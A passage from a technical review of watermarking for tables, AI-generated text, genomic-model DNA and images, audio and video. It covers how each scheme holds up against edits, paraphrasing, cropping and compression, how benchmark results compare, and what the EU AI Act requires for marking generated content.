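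Targeted deletion also damages the attacker's copy of the data more than deleting the same share of rows at random. On the Beijing dataset, targeted deletion of 10% of the rows raised the error from 0.308 to 0.484 for averaging queries that match about 20% of the rows. Random deletion of 10% raised it only to 0.309.

Zhao and colleagues tested both of their adaptive attacks on their own scheme, TAB-DRW. One attack embeds more watermarks over the first, using random keys. On the Default dataset, three rounds lowered the average score from 35.8 to 19.4, but after ten rounds it had risen to 26.3. An attack that works less well after more rounds is probably not the best one available, so TAB-DRW's survival is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears from the scores.

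### Who runs the tests

All three comparisons were run by groups that had proposed one of the schemes tested, and each group's own scheme ranked at or near the top. The choice of settings and attacks can produce this result even if the tests are run fairly. Xia and colleagues built TableMark to withstand 10% deletion, or 20% on Phishing, but tested it at 5%. Zhao and colleagues left columns with extreme distributions out of TAB-DRW's mark, but applied the green-interval scheme to every numerical column and TabularMark to the first one.

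They also had to adapt the green-interval scheme to whole numbers by moving the decimal point one place before marking and moving it back afterwards. The scheme's score of 16.5 on Adult, which has no continuous columns, therefore comes from a version that its designers didn't propose.

Che and colleagues used the original authors' code for five of the seven rival schemes. For the other two, they used code from TabularMark's authors (S2R2W) and MUSE's authors (the green-interval scheme). Lingyang Chu co-wrote both the RaMark and TabularMark papers, which gives the group some reason to treat TabularMark fairly.

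Results that rival groups agree on are more trustworthy than any single ranking. Zhao and colleagues found that noise quickly weakens TabularMark and the green-interval scheme, and Che and colleagues found the same using different datasets, noise rules and versions of TabularMark. Zhu and colleagues' published row-deletion scores for TabWak follow the same square-root rule as the scores from the later re-run, even where the starting scores differ by a factor of three.

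## Insertions and deletions in AI-generated text and DNA

Unlike the rows of a table, the words of a text have a fixed order, which a watermark can use to match each token (a word or word piece) to part of the key. But deleting one token moves every later token one place earlier, so some detectors check all of those tokens against the wrong part of the key.

### Position, context and fixed-list keys

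Before writing each token, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling-phase scheme uses the key to favour some of these tokens, which researchers call green, like the green intervals for numbers. The detector works out which tokens were green at each position in the text and counts the positions that contain one.

A scheme with a position key uses a long list of random entries, one for each token, in order. A scheme with a context key hashes the few preceding tokens together with the secret key, so the green tokens depend on those preceding tokens. A scheme with a fixed list keeps the same green tokens throughout the text.

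Suppose a model writes 200 tokens and 75% of them are green, with half the vocabulary green at each position. The detector finds 150 green tokens where chance would give 100, for a z-score of 7.1. With a four-token context, the detector can't score the first four tokens, which lowers the z-score to 7.0.

| Edit | Position key | Four-token context | Fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
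| Replace one token in the middle | 7.0 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| Delete the first token | about 0 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| Delete the 101st token | 3.5 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Replace a random 10% of the tokens | 6.4 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Replace a random 20% of the tokens | 5.7 | 2.3 | 5.7 |

Deleting the first token defeats the position key because the detector then compares each of the other 199 tokens with the key entry meant for its neighbour. Losing a marker row from a table causes the same kind of shift. With the four-token context, one substitution spoils at most five tokens, the new one and the four after it, because later tokens keep their original context. With the fixed list, an edit spoils only the edited token.

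Context keys do worse when edits are frequent, because a token counts toward detection only if its whole context also survives. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, say that replacing 20% of the tokens is enough to defeat a four-token context. This is true if the replacements are evenly spaced, since no run of five tokens stays intact, but random replacements leave about a third of the signal.

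*Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023) proposes a fixed list and states that it is twice as robust to edits as a key based on the previous token. This is consistent with one substitution spoiling one token instead of two.

But a fixed list of favored tokens is also the easiest to discover, because the same tokens are unusually common in every marked text. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) raise the same concern even about keys based on one preceding token, and they use longer contexts where the scheme has to stay secret. Short contexts can also make the text repetitive. This happened when Kuditipudi and colleagues asked a model for lists, because the comma or line break before each item kept producing the same key.

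Kirchenbauer and colleagues also tested a compromise that hashes each of the four preceding tokens separately and uses only the smallest hash to set the key. Replacing one of those tokens then changes the key only if the old or the new token has the smallest hash, which happens 40% of the time. One substitution therefore spoils 2.6 tokens on average instead of five. The watermark survived paraphrasing better under this rule than under one that combines all four tokens, but the text was less varied.

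### Searching for the alignment

Kuditipudi and colleagues chose a position key because it lets a single text follow the model's unwatermarked probabilities exactly. To handle shifts, their detector aligns the text with the key using a form of edit distance, the smallest number of edits needed to turn one sequence into another.

Let D(i, j) be the lowest cost of aligning the first i tokens with the first j key entries. The detector computes

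D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j−1) + c(i, j), D(i−1, j) + γ, D(i, j−1) + γ }.

The first option matches token i with entry j, and c(i, j) is low if they fit well. The other two skip a token or an entry at a fixed penalty γ. If someone has deleted the first token, skipping one entry realigns the other 199 tokens with their key entries. A low penalty lets the detector tolerate more edits, but it also gives unmarked text more ways to fit the key by chance. The detector therefore compares the result with the best alignments that random keys produce.

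This search takes a lot of computation because each text starts at a random place in the key, and the detector has to try every starting place. For 200 tokens and a key of 256 entries, that takes about 10 million steps (256 × 200²), compared with 200 look-ups for a fixed list. A shorter key would take less computation to search, but answers would repeat sooner. Golowich and Moitra (2025) note in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* that a key with n starting places allows at most n different answers to the same prompt. A repeat becomes likely after about √n requests, or 16 for a key of 256 entries.

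In the original tests on two small language models, 35 tokens were enough to detect the watermark at p ≤ 0.01, even after random edits to 40–50% of the tokens. With an instruction-following model, only about a quarter of the responses reached that level even without edits, although their median length was around 100 tokens. The watermark had little room to influence this model's choice of tokens, because the model gave the tokens it chose an average probability of 0.72, compared with 0.33 and 0.41 for the other two.

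A detector that uses a context key doesn't have to align the text, but it may still have to find the marked part of a document. If someone pastes the 200-token text into 1,800 tokens of human writing, the z-score for the whole document is only 2.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore compute a z-score for every continuous span and keep the highest. The span made up of the pasted text still scores about 7.

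Searching many spans requires a higher threshold, just as trying many keys does. A document of 2,000 tokens has about two million spans, which would raise the threshold from 3.1 to about 6.1 if the spans were independent tests. Because the spans overlap, that threshold is stricter than necessary, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues set theirs by running the search on unmarked text. In their tests, the search clearly helped when only 10% of a document was marked, but made little difference when more of it was marked.

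### Pseudorandom codes

Communications engineers have long had the same problem. Yazdani and Ardakani (2012), in *Reliable communication over non-binary insertion/deletion channels*, explain that a single uncorrected insertion or deletion can cause a burst of errors because the receiver doesn't know where it happened. The first remedy, in 1962, was to insert known marker sequences into the signal. Davey and MacKay later combined the whole message with a known pattern, which the receiver uses to track how far the signal has shifted. They called this a watermark code, although its purpose is to keep the receiver synchronized, not to prove origin. Yazdani and Ardakani's related method could correct about 2,900 insertions and deletions in a block of 10,012 symbols.

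These methods assume that the sender controls every symbol. A text watermark has to leave most of the choice to the language model and also hide the pattern. For this purpose, Christ and Gunn introduced pseudorandom codes in 2024, which are error-correcting codes whose codewords look random to anyone without the key. But their watermark could handle deletions only if they were random, and only under an unrealistic assumption about the language model.

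Golowich and Moitra avoid both restrictions by storing positions instead of bits. Take the codeword 01101001. If a text carried these bits in order and someone deleted the first, the other seven would each move up one position, and five of them would no longer match the codeword. Golowich and Moitra instead list the positions of the 1s, which are 2, 3, 5 and 8, in any order. The decoder writes a 1 in each listed position and a 0 everywhere else. Deleting the symbol 5 then changes only the fifth bit, because the other symbols still refer to the same positions. An insertion also changes at most one bit, and a substitution at most two.

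The scheme puts these symbols into text using a secret hash function that assigns every token in the vocabulary to a symbol. At each step, it picks a token with the required symbol if the model gives such tokens enough probability. Otherwise it picks another token, in a way that keeps the model's overall probabilities the same. Many symbols are therefore wrong before anyone edits the text, and the code has to correct these errors too. The detector tries to decode every continuous stretch of the text.

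The main theorem states that for any constant α > 0, the detector almost certainly finds the mark in a text of L tokens after up to cα²L insertions, deletions and substitutions, where c is a fixed constant. No efficient algorithm without the key can tell marked text from unmarked text. The theorem has three conditions:

- The text must be unpredictable enough. Its entropy, a measure of how freely the model could choose, must be at least about 6α times the maximum, plus a fixed amount that rules out short texts.
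- The vocabulary must be large, and the required size grows steeply as α shrinks.
- A certain kind of pseudorandom function must exist, in which each output depends on only a few input bits. Cryptographers consider this plausible but haven't proved it.

A "constant fraction" of edits means the tolerated share doesn't shrink as the text gets longer. If the share were 1%, the watermark would survive 10 edits in 1,000 tokens or 100 in 10,000, even if an editor chose the places that damage it most. Kuditipudi and colleagues had proved this for substitutions, but the share their proof covers for insertions and deletions shrinks as the aligned block gets longer.

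A constant share can still be tiny. Golowich and Moitra give no value for c, and halving α reduces the tolerated share to a quarter. The vocabulary condition is even further from practice. One step of the proof requires a vocabulary of at least (8S/α)^(2/α) tokens, where S is the number of code symbols. With only 100 symbols and α = 0.1, which already requires text with 60% of the maximum entropy, the vocabulary would need about 10^78 tokens, compared with roughly 100,000 in real vocabularies.

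Golowich and Moitra suggest combining consecutive tokens into larger ones to get a bigger vocabulary. But if each group has a fixed length, inserting one token shifts the contents of every later group. Their construction shows that a watermark can in principle survive a constant fraction of edits, but it isn't ready to use with current models.

### Paraphrasing and SynthID-Text

Paraphrasing can change far more of the text than these guarantees cover, but early tests were encouraging. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite marked text, AUC stayed above 0.85 with 200 tokens. They also paid graduate students to try to remove the mark by paraphrasing, and the detector still found it after about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. Paraphrases tend to keep some of the original phrases, and these provide more evidence as the text gets longer. By the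 square-root rule, if a fifth of the signal survives, the detector needs 25 times as much text to reach the same z-score.

*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern with newer tools. Paraphrasing with GPT-5 mini and translating into Chinese and back each weakened the watermark, but longer texts recovered some of the signal.

SynthID-Text, the scheme Google has deployed, uses a context key of four tokens. In each layer of what its developers call a tournament, the key and the context give every candidate token a random mark bit g(x), which is 0 or 1. The scheme then changes the candidate's probability from p(x) to

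p(x) × (1 + g(x) − G),

where G is the total probability of the candidates whose bit is 1. If G is 40%, those candidates become 1.6 times as likely and the others 0.6 times. The public version repeats this in 30 layers with fresh bits. Averaged over all keys, the model's probabilities stay the same. If the model is certain of the next token, the formula changes nothing, so predictable text carries almost no mark.

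*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested SynthID-Text in a configuration from the MarkLLM toolkit. Paraphrasing removed the mark from 58 of the 59 texts in which the detector had found it. The paper also tested an earlier context-key scheme and a fixed-list scheme, and for both, paraphrasing removed the mark from every text in which the detector had found it.

However, the SynthID-Text result is weak evidence of how much signal paraphrasing removes, because the mark was barely detectable before any editing. The detector recognised only 20% of unedited marked texts and wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked ones. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the average marked text would have scored less than one standard deviation above the average unmarked text. The paper also cites a 2025 test in which the detection rate started higher and fell to 49.8% after paraphrasing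 and 23.2% after translation.

*Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a model to follow watermarking instructions in its prompt. The paper reports AUC for three kinds of watermark.

| Edit | AUC, weakest to strongest mark |
|---|---|
| None | 0.993–0.999 |
| Translation into French and back | 0.932–0.979 |
| One paraphrase | 0.873–0.897 |
| Three successive paraphrases | 0.796–0.872 |
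| Summarising, then expanding again | 0.597–0.887 |

Two of the watermarks scored higher after two paraphrases than after one, so small differences in these figures mean little. If scores follow a bell curve, even a detector with an AUC of 0.87 would catch only about 7% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Another approach ties the key to the meaning of the text instead of its exact tokens, so a synonym hardly changes the key. The detector in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) generally caught more watermarked texts after synonym substitution than after deletion. The method also did better than rival methods after translation into German or French. After paraphrasing, which method caught the most texts at a 1% false positive rate depended on whether the detection threshold was set using human writing or the model's own unmarked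 text.

### DNA written in six-base tokens

Adding a letter to an English text usually changes only the tokens nearby. In DNA, it can change all the tokens that follow. Many genomic language models, which generate DNA the way other models generate text, write it in tokens of six bases. The finished sequence doesn't show where one token ends and the next begins. If someone inserts a T at the start of a sequence, the tokens change as follows:

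- before: ACGTAC GGATCC TTAGCA
- after: TACGTA CGGATC CTTAGC A

When a DNA model writes several bases per token, inserting or deleting one base can change every later token. A watermark key computed from the preceding tokens can't recover, because those tokens change too. A fixed green list doesn't help, since the new tokens are green only by chance, and a detector that aligns tokens has no surviving tokens to align after the edit. A model that wrote one base at a time wouldn't have this problem.

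The original bases are still there, though, so a detector that starts reading one base later recovers the original tokens. In *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking*, Provatas, Galanopoulos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) built a detector that tries every possible starting point. They added the SynthID tournament to two models, Carbon-500M and GENERator-v2 1.2B. Each model continued 1,544 prompts of 384 real bases twice, adding 3,072 bases each time and producing 3,088 watermarked sequences per model.

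The detector doesn't know where the generated part begins, how the model divided it into tokens, or which of DNA's two strands it is on. It therefore scores windows of 384, 768, 1,536 and 3,072 bases at every possible start on both strands. For a sequence of 3,456 bases, the number of windows is

2 × (3,073 + 2,689 + 1,921 + 385) = 16,136.

In each window, the detector counts the mark bits that equal 1 and calculates the probability of getting at least that many by chance. It multiplies the smallest of these probabilities by 16,136 and reports a mark if the result is at most 1%. This correction raises the z-score a window needs from 2.3 to about 4.85.

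Raising the threshold to account for the number of windows searched makes little difference, because the marks were very strong. In a typical unedited sequence, 74% of about 15,000 mark bits were 1, which gives a z-score of about 59. Even with 24 million windows, as in a sequence of three million bases, the threshold would be only about 6.1. Computing time could matter more, since the search took 0.1 seconds for 3,456 bases and 0.9 seconds for a sequence four times as long.

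The detector found all 3,088 marked sequences from each model, both unedited and after one random substitution, insertion or deletion. Provatas and colleagues then made more edits, and each insertion or deletion added or removed one to five bases.

| Edits per 3,072 bases | Found after substitutions | Found after insertions or deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | all |
| 61 (2%) | all | all but one sequence |
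| 154 (5%) | all but one sequence | 93–94% |
| 307 (10%) | 19–20% | 5–6% |

A single insertion still weakened the evidence considerably. In Carbon's sequences, it raised the median chance probability for the best window from about 10^-793 to 10^-442. A loss of this size is expected, because an insertion at a random point leaves, on average, three-quarters of the sequence on its longer side. If the detector reads the whole sequence with that side's token boundaries, the share of 1s falls from 74% to 68%, giving a probability of about 10^-440.

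The same kind of calculation shows why the detector fails at a substitution rate between 5% and 10%. A token keeps its signal only if its own six bases and the 24 bases of its context are all unchanged. At a 5% rate, about 21% of tokens do, and the expected z-score for the longest window is about 13. At 10%, only 4% do, and the expected score is 2.5, below the threshold. Insertions and deletions do more damage because the surviving stretches have different token boundaries, and each window can use only one set.

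The detector falsely flagged 0.1% to 0.2% of unmarked sequences, well under the 1% limit, because overlapping windows make the correction stricter than necessary. When Provatas and colleagues counted a prompt as a false positive if either of its two unmarked sequences triggered the detector, the highest upper confidence bound was 0.85%. With the wrong key, one upper bound exceeded the limit, at 1.015%.

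The watermark had no detectable effect on 14 measures, including the probability the model assigned to its own sequences and how often each base occurred. None of these measures shows whether the DNA would work in a cell. The study also does not establish the shortest generated stretch that the detector can recognise. The agreement between the two models is only limited evidence that the method works generally, because they share much of their training data.

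Provatas and colleagues placed every edit at random and didn't test an adaptive attack. Random edits leave some longer stretches untouched by chance, and the detector depends on those stretches at high edit rates. The detection rates at 5% therefore don't show how well the watermark would survive a deliberate attack.

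## How provenance watermarks for images, audio and video are tested

A provenance watermark shows where a picture, recording or video came from. It has to stay readable after apps compress the file, shrink it and cut parts off when people share it. Two recent benchmarks tested how well current watermarks survive such changes. *WARP* (2026), by Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, covers only images. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), by Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, also covers audio and video.

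Most edits to media have a rough counterpart among the edits to tables.

| Edit to a table | Images | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Compression, resizing, blur | MP3 compression, background noise | Re-encoding at lower quality |
| Deletion | Cropping | Trimming | Cropping, trimming, dropped frames |
| Insertion | Padding, text or stickers on top | Splicing in another recording | Added frames, a clip within a clip |

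Adding a sticker or padding to an image is only roughly like adding rows to a table. A sticker hides the pixels beneath it, so it is closer to replacing values in the table. Padding keeps the whole picture visible but moves it within the frame.

### Cropping and the pixel grid

Cropping an image can change the position of every remaining pixel, whereas deleting a row from a table leaves the other rows unchanged. Suppose a scheme stores its bits in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, counted from the top left corner. If someone crops three pixels off the left edge, the detector's blocks no longer line up with the original ones, so it reads parts of two neighbouring blocks as one. Deleting the first token of a text similarly misaligns a watermark keyed to token position.

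Many detectors also rescale each image to a fixed size before reading the watermark. If someone crops an image to the middle half of its width and height, rescaling makes everything in it twice the size the detector was designed for.

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested this crop, which leaves a quarter of the image. Even if each bit had been stored in only one spot, a detector that stayed aligned with the image would read about 62.5% of the bits correctly, because it would get the surviving quarter right and half of the rest by chance. TrustMark-Q read 51.0% and Video Seal 50.3%, hardly better than guessing. Missing pixels can't explain such low scores, so both detectors must have lost their alignment with the image.

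Watermark Anything, which looks for the mark separately at every pixel, still read 96.4% of its bits. PixelSeal read 82.6%.

### Bit accuracy and detection

These percentages measure bit accuracy, the share of payload bits the detector reads correctly after an edit. Abud and colleagues mostly report the share of wrong bits instead.

Bit accuracy alone doesn't show whether a detector would recognise a file. Kazempourradi and colleagues accept a file if at least k of its n decoded bits match the expected payload. They choose k so that random bits would pass at most one time in a million.

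With a 32-bit payload, 30 bits have to match. If an edit leaves each bit correct with a probability of 90%, the average file has only 28.8 matching bits. The chance of 30 or more is

0.9³² + 32 × 0.1 × 0.9³¹ + 496 × 0.1² × 0.9³⁰ = 37%.

The detector would therefore miss nearly two-thirds of the marked files despite 90% bit accuracy. The same calculation gives very different results for longer payloads.

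| Payload | Matches needed | Detected at 90% bit accuracy | At 80% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 30 | 37% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 100 bits | 74 | over 99.9% | 94% | 22% |
| 256 bits | 167 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 96% |

A 16-bit payload can't meet this standard at all, because even a perfect match occurs by chance in one of 65,536 unmarked files.

After cropping, PixelSeal recovers 82.6% of its bits correctly, far above the 65% needed for detection with its 256-bit payload. Watermark Anything recovers 96.4%, but its payload is only 32 bits, so detection would fail on about one image in ten if the bit errors were independent.

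These figures are approximate because real errors aren't independent. After JPEG compression, PixelSeal at a low strength kept 98.8% of its bits. If the errors had been independent, about 5% of the images would have had no wrong bits. The actual share was 32%, so the errors must have been concentrated in the more difficult images.

In that test, confirming an expected payload was also easier than reading an unknown one. All 85 images passed the check for the expected payload, but only 27 returned all 256 bits correctly. A service that has to read an unknown identifier would need a stronger mark or an error-correcting code.

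### Measuring quality

PSNR is a common measure of how much a watermark changes an image. It depends on the average squared difference between the original and marked pixels, and a higher value means a smaller change. PixelSeal at the same low strength reached 48.3 decibels, which corresponds to a typical difference of about one brightness step out of 255. TrustMark-Q reached 42.1 decibels, a typical difference of about two steps.

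PSNR doesn't show whether a viewer would notice the change. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore rely mainly on FLIP, which estimates the differences people see when they switch back and forth between two images. For speech they use PESQ, a model of perceived quality, and for video they use VMAF, a similar measure.

Measuring quality after an edit is harder because comparing pixels gives a rotated photograph a very poor score even if it looks fine. Abud and colleagues therefore also use models that score the edited image without comparing it to the original.

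### WARP's tests of images

Abud and colleagues tested 32 schemes, 26 that add the mark to a finished image and six that add it during generation. They used 34 kinds of edit in 40 settings, including deliberate attempts to remove the mark. The ordinary edits include compression, blur, noise, cropping, rotation and a simulated photograph of a screen. The main tests used 1,000 images each from COCO, a collection of photographs, and DiffusionDB, a collection of AI-generated pictures. In total, they processed more than 2.8 million images.

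The main result for each scheme is the share of marked images it detects at a false positive rate of 0.01%. For marks with a payload, Abud and colleagues calculated the detection threshold by assuming that unmarked images produce random bits. They tested this assumption for TrustMark on 100,000 unmarked photographs. The bits weren't perfectly random, but the calculated and measured detection rates were close at false positive rates of 1% or less. They didn't repeat the test for the other schemes.

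The METR scheme has a payload of only 10 bits. About one in 1,024 unmarked images (0.1%) would match all 10 bits by chance, so counting matching bits can't give a false positive rate as low as 0.01%. This makes METR's reported detection rates hard to interpret.

Many modern schemes survived moderate compression, blur, changes in brightness and small crops. Rotation by 30 degrees defeated many of them, although it removes far less of the picture than a large crop. DWSF, MaskWM and DFT Circle did better because they have a built-in way to realign the image. DFT Circle hides its mark on a circle in the image's frequency spectrum. Rotating the image also rotates the spectrum, but the circle stays in the same place. SyncSeal adds a separate alignment signal and can work alongside other watermarks.

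Detectors read watermarks more accurately in large images than in small ones. After JPEG compression at quality 50, the average share of wrong bits was 20% for images of 299 by 299 pixels and 7% for images of about 2,040 by 1,300. Abud and colleagues explain that most detectors shrink a large image before reading it, which averages out much of the compression damage. The 299 by 299 images are smaller than some detectors' working size, so they don't get this benefit.

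Payload length also affects detection, especially with a strict threshold. HiDDeN, an early neural scheme with 30 bits, detected 82% of marked images at a false positive rate of 10%, but only 1% at a rate of one in 100 million, where all 30 bits have to match. The detection rates are averages over all the edits, including deliberate removal.

Carrying more bits doesn't always make a watermark more robust, because the bits must share the limited space in the image. ChunkySeal carries 1,024 bits and was no more robust than PixelSeal, which carries 256.

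StegaStamp and Robust-Wide were the most robust of the schemes that mark finished images. Across all the edits, they misread 8% to 11% of their bits, compared with about 34% for DWT-DCT, an older scheme that changes selected frequencies. StegaStamp also damaged image quality the most. Unlike Che and colleagues' tests on tables, WARP doesn't compare schemes at an equal loss of quality, so part of StegaStamp's lead comes from its stronger mark.

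Abud and colleagues also added a second watermark to images that already had one, as a company might do with a picture from another source. Most of the original marks remained readable when the second came from a different scheme, and marks built in during generation were almost unaffected.

Across the benchmark, deliberate removal defeated more schemes than ordinary processing did.

### Soft bindings

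Kazempourradi and colleagues studied watermarks for use with C2PA, an industry standard for content provenance. C2PA attaches a manifest, a signed record of a file's origin and edits. A cryptographic link ties the manifest to the file's exact bytes, so resizing the file or taking a screenshot breaks the link. Uploading the file to a platform often removes the manifest.

A soft binding lets a service find the manifest again from the content itself. It can be a watermark that carries an identifier, or it can be a fingerprint, a short description calculated from the picture or sound. The service compares the fingerprint with those in a registry to find the matching manifest. This fingerprint adds nothing to the file, unlike the buyer-specific marks that older database papers call fingerprints.

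Kazempourradi and colleagues tested 12 watermarking methods in 25 configurations for images, seven for audio and seven for video. They marked 85 images, 46 audio clips and six video clips of 2.5 seconds each, then applied 14 edits to the images, 10 to the audio and eight to the video. To qualify for the ranking, a configuration needed an open licence, evidence of few false positives, and a bit accuracy of at least 95% after ordinary compression, both on average and on the most difficult group of files.

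Of the 25 image configurations, 18 qualified, and all 18 survived the tested compression, resizing, blur and brightness changes. PixelSeal had the best balance of quality, robustness, speed and cost, but its mark can't be made much fainter and still qualify. At two-thirds of the winning strength, its bit accuracy fell to 90.7%, below the required 95%. The detector would still have recognised 84 of the 85 images from their expected payload, so the 95% rule is much stricter than detection requires.

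### TrustMark's error correction and false positives

TrustMark is the only scheme in the comparison with an error-correcting code. The code let it recover every identifier exactly after JPEG compression at its default strength. But the code also caused false positives when the detector accepted any valid identifier, because correcting wrong bits makes chance matches more likely.

Kazempourradi and colleagues ran the detector four times on each of 85 unmarked images, once on the untouched version and once after each of three mild edits. Between 5.9% and 15.3% of the images triggered at least one false detection, depending on the TrustMark variant. When the detector had to find a particular expected payload, none of the images triggered a false detection.

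The explanation that random strings often lie close to a valid one seems incomplete. TrustMark's setting here uses 61 data bits and 35 check bits and corrects up to five errors, so only about 0.2% of random strings should pass, but the measured rates were 2.1% to 4.4% per attempt. This may be because the detector also accepts other code formats, or because unmarked images produce patterns that aren't random.

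Zero false positives among 85 images only shows that the true rate is probably below about 4%. Showing by observation alone that it is below 0.1% would take 3,688 independent unmarked images with no false positives. The evidence for lower rates therefore comes from the calculation with random bits.

### Audio and video

In the audio tests, a watermark's survival depended heavily on which frequencies carried it. Kazempourradi and colleagues converted recordings to a sampling rate of 8 kHz and back, which removes all frequencies above 4 kHz, much as a telephone line does. AudioSeal's base version kept 99.9% of its bits because most of its signal is below about 2 kHz. The streaming version, which puts most of its signal between 4 and 6 kHz, kept 50.5%. Both versions kept more than 99% after ordinary MP3 compression.

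MP3 compression can also delay a recording slightly, which might put it out of alignment with the detector. In the main tests, Kazempourradi and colleagues realigned each recording with the original, which a detector couldn't do in practice. They then repeated the tests without realignment, and AudioSeal and WavMark did just as well. AudioSeal reads the recording frame by frame, while WavMark searches for a pattern that marks where to start.

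On video, PixelSeal and Video Seal each failed the 95% rule on one clip at their default strength. Doubling the strength fixed this, but increasing it further made the mark less reliable. Video Seal's bit accuracy after compression fell from 100% at a strength of 0.4 to 95.4% at 1.1. Kazempourradi and colleagues suggest that compression damages such a strong pattern and that the detector was not trained on marks that strong. Every clip still passed the test for its expected payload. Six clips are too few to rank the schemes reliably.

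The detector's output can depend on the type of processor used. When two types of processor decoded the same 13 files, the payload differed by one or two bits in two of the files. The processors had converted the video's colours slightly differently before the detector read the frames.

### Watermarks and fingerprints together

In another experiment, Kazempourradi and colleagues applied a wider range of edits to marked files, then used a watermark or a fingerprint to try to match each edited copy to its source. The edits included rotation, overlays, background noise, speed changes, and the insertion of clips into other videos.

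| | Images | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | TrustMark-Q, 62% | AudioSeal, 24% | Video Seal, 92% |
| Fingerprint | DINOv2, 61% | Chromaprint, 67% | ISCC Video-Code, 62% |
| Either | 69% | 71% | 92% |

The watermark results aren't directly comparable, because TrustMark and AudioSeal had to return the exact payload, while Video Seal only had to match 167 of its 256 bits. The test therefore doesn't show that Video Seal could pick the right file out of a large registry. AudioSeal's use in a large registry is also limited, because its 16-bit payload can distinguish at most 65,536 recordings.

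The image methods failed on different edits. TrustMark withstood noise and text overlays better, while the DINOv2 fingerprint better withstood padding and a five-degree rotation, which moved the watermark out of alignment with TrustMark's detector. Changing the pitch, tempo or speed of audio defeated both AudioSeal and Chromaprint. A speed change stretches or shrinks the whole recording, so it can disrupt alignment even though it removes little of the sound.

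Video Seal passed the cropping test on videos, although it had failed on still images cropped to half their width and height. The video detector combines evidence from all the frames, which may help, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Adding a watermark can also change a file's fingerprint. After marking with TrustMark, 62% of the images no longer matched the ISCC Image-Code of their unmarked originals. A service that uses both should calculate the fingerprint from the marked version.

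The three researchers work for Original Pictures Technologies, which develops provenance software but none of the tested watermarks. They report that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote code to run and analyse the benchmark and drafted the text. The researchers designed the study, supervised the measurements, and reviewed the code and text. They published the code and results, so others can check the calculations and repeat the tests.

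### What outsiders can check about deployed systems

Neither benchmark includes SynthID-Image, Google's watermark for AI-generated images. Google's own paper, *SynthID-Image* (2025), describes a system in which one neural network adds the mark after the image is generated and another detects it, so the system works with any image generator. Google can adapt the payload to different uses. The paper discusses how to set the detection threshold and when the detector should return no verdict, and it gives test results for one variant.

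Outsiders have tested SynthID-Text with public code, but they can run fewer checks on a closed detector. If they can submit files, they can edit images known to carry the watermark and count how many the detector still flags. Without the payload length and threshold, they can't calculate the false positive rate and would have to measure it on thousands of unmarked images. They also can't tell whether a missed image had lost its signal or scored just below the threshold.

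### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible". The European Commission says this standard takes into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Kazempourradi and colleagues note that the Act doesn't prescribe a technique or set any thresholds.

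The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave providers of older systems more time to comply. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the deadline for systems already on the market before 2 August was 2 December 2026, so the duty now covers them too.

Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) led the drafting of the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June. The code doesn't rely on one technique because no single technique currently meets all four legal requirements, according to Tech Policy Press. The law firm Freshfields says that, in practice, most providers need at least two layers of marking. One layer is enough for AI built into a closed physical product and for free-form text, which can't carry metadata.

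Another law firm, PLMJ, describes the main layers as digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark that is difficult to remove. Providers may add fingerprints or log what their systems produce, but these measures aren't sufficient on their own.

Providers can sign the code and follow it to show that they comply. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed it as adequate. The Commission says enforcement for companies that sign will focus on whether they follow the code. Companies that don't sign still have to meet the legal requirements.

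According to Mondaq, a draft of the code called for watermarks that survive common processing such as compression, resizing and changes of format. Many current schemes can do this, but cropping and rotation, which are not among those examples, defeat many of the same schemes. Watermark Anything reached 96.4% bit accuracy after a large crop, although its payload is only 32 bits. That result would weaken a provider's argument that surviving such a crop isn't yet technically feasible. The standard may also rise as the technology improves, and the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, plans to review the code at least every two years.
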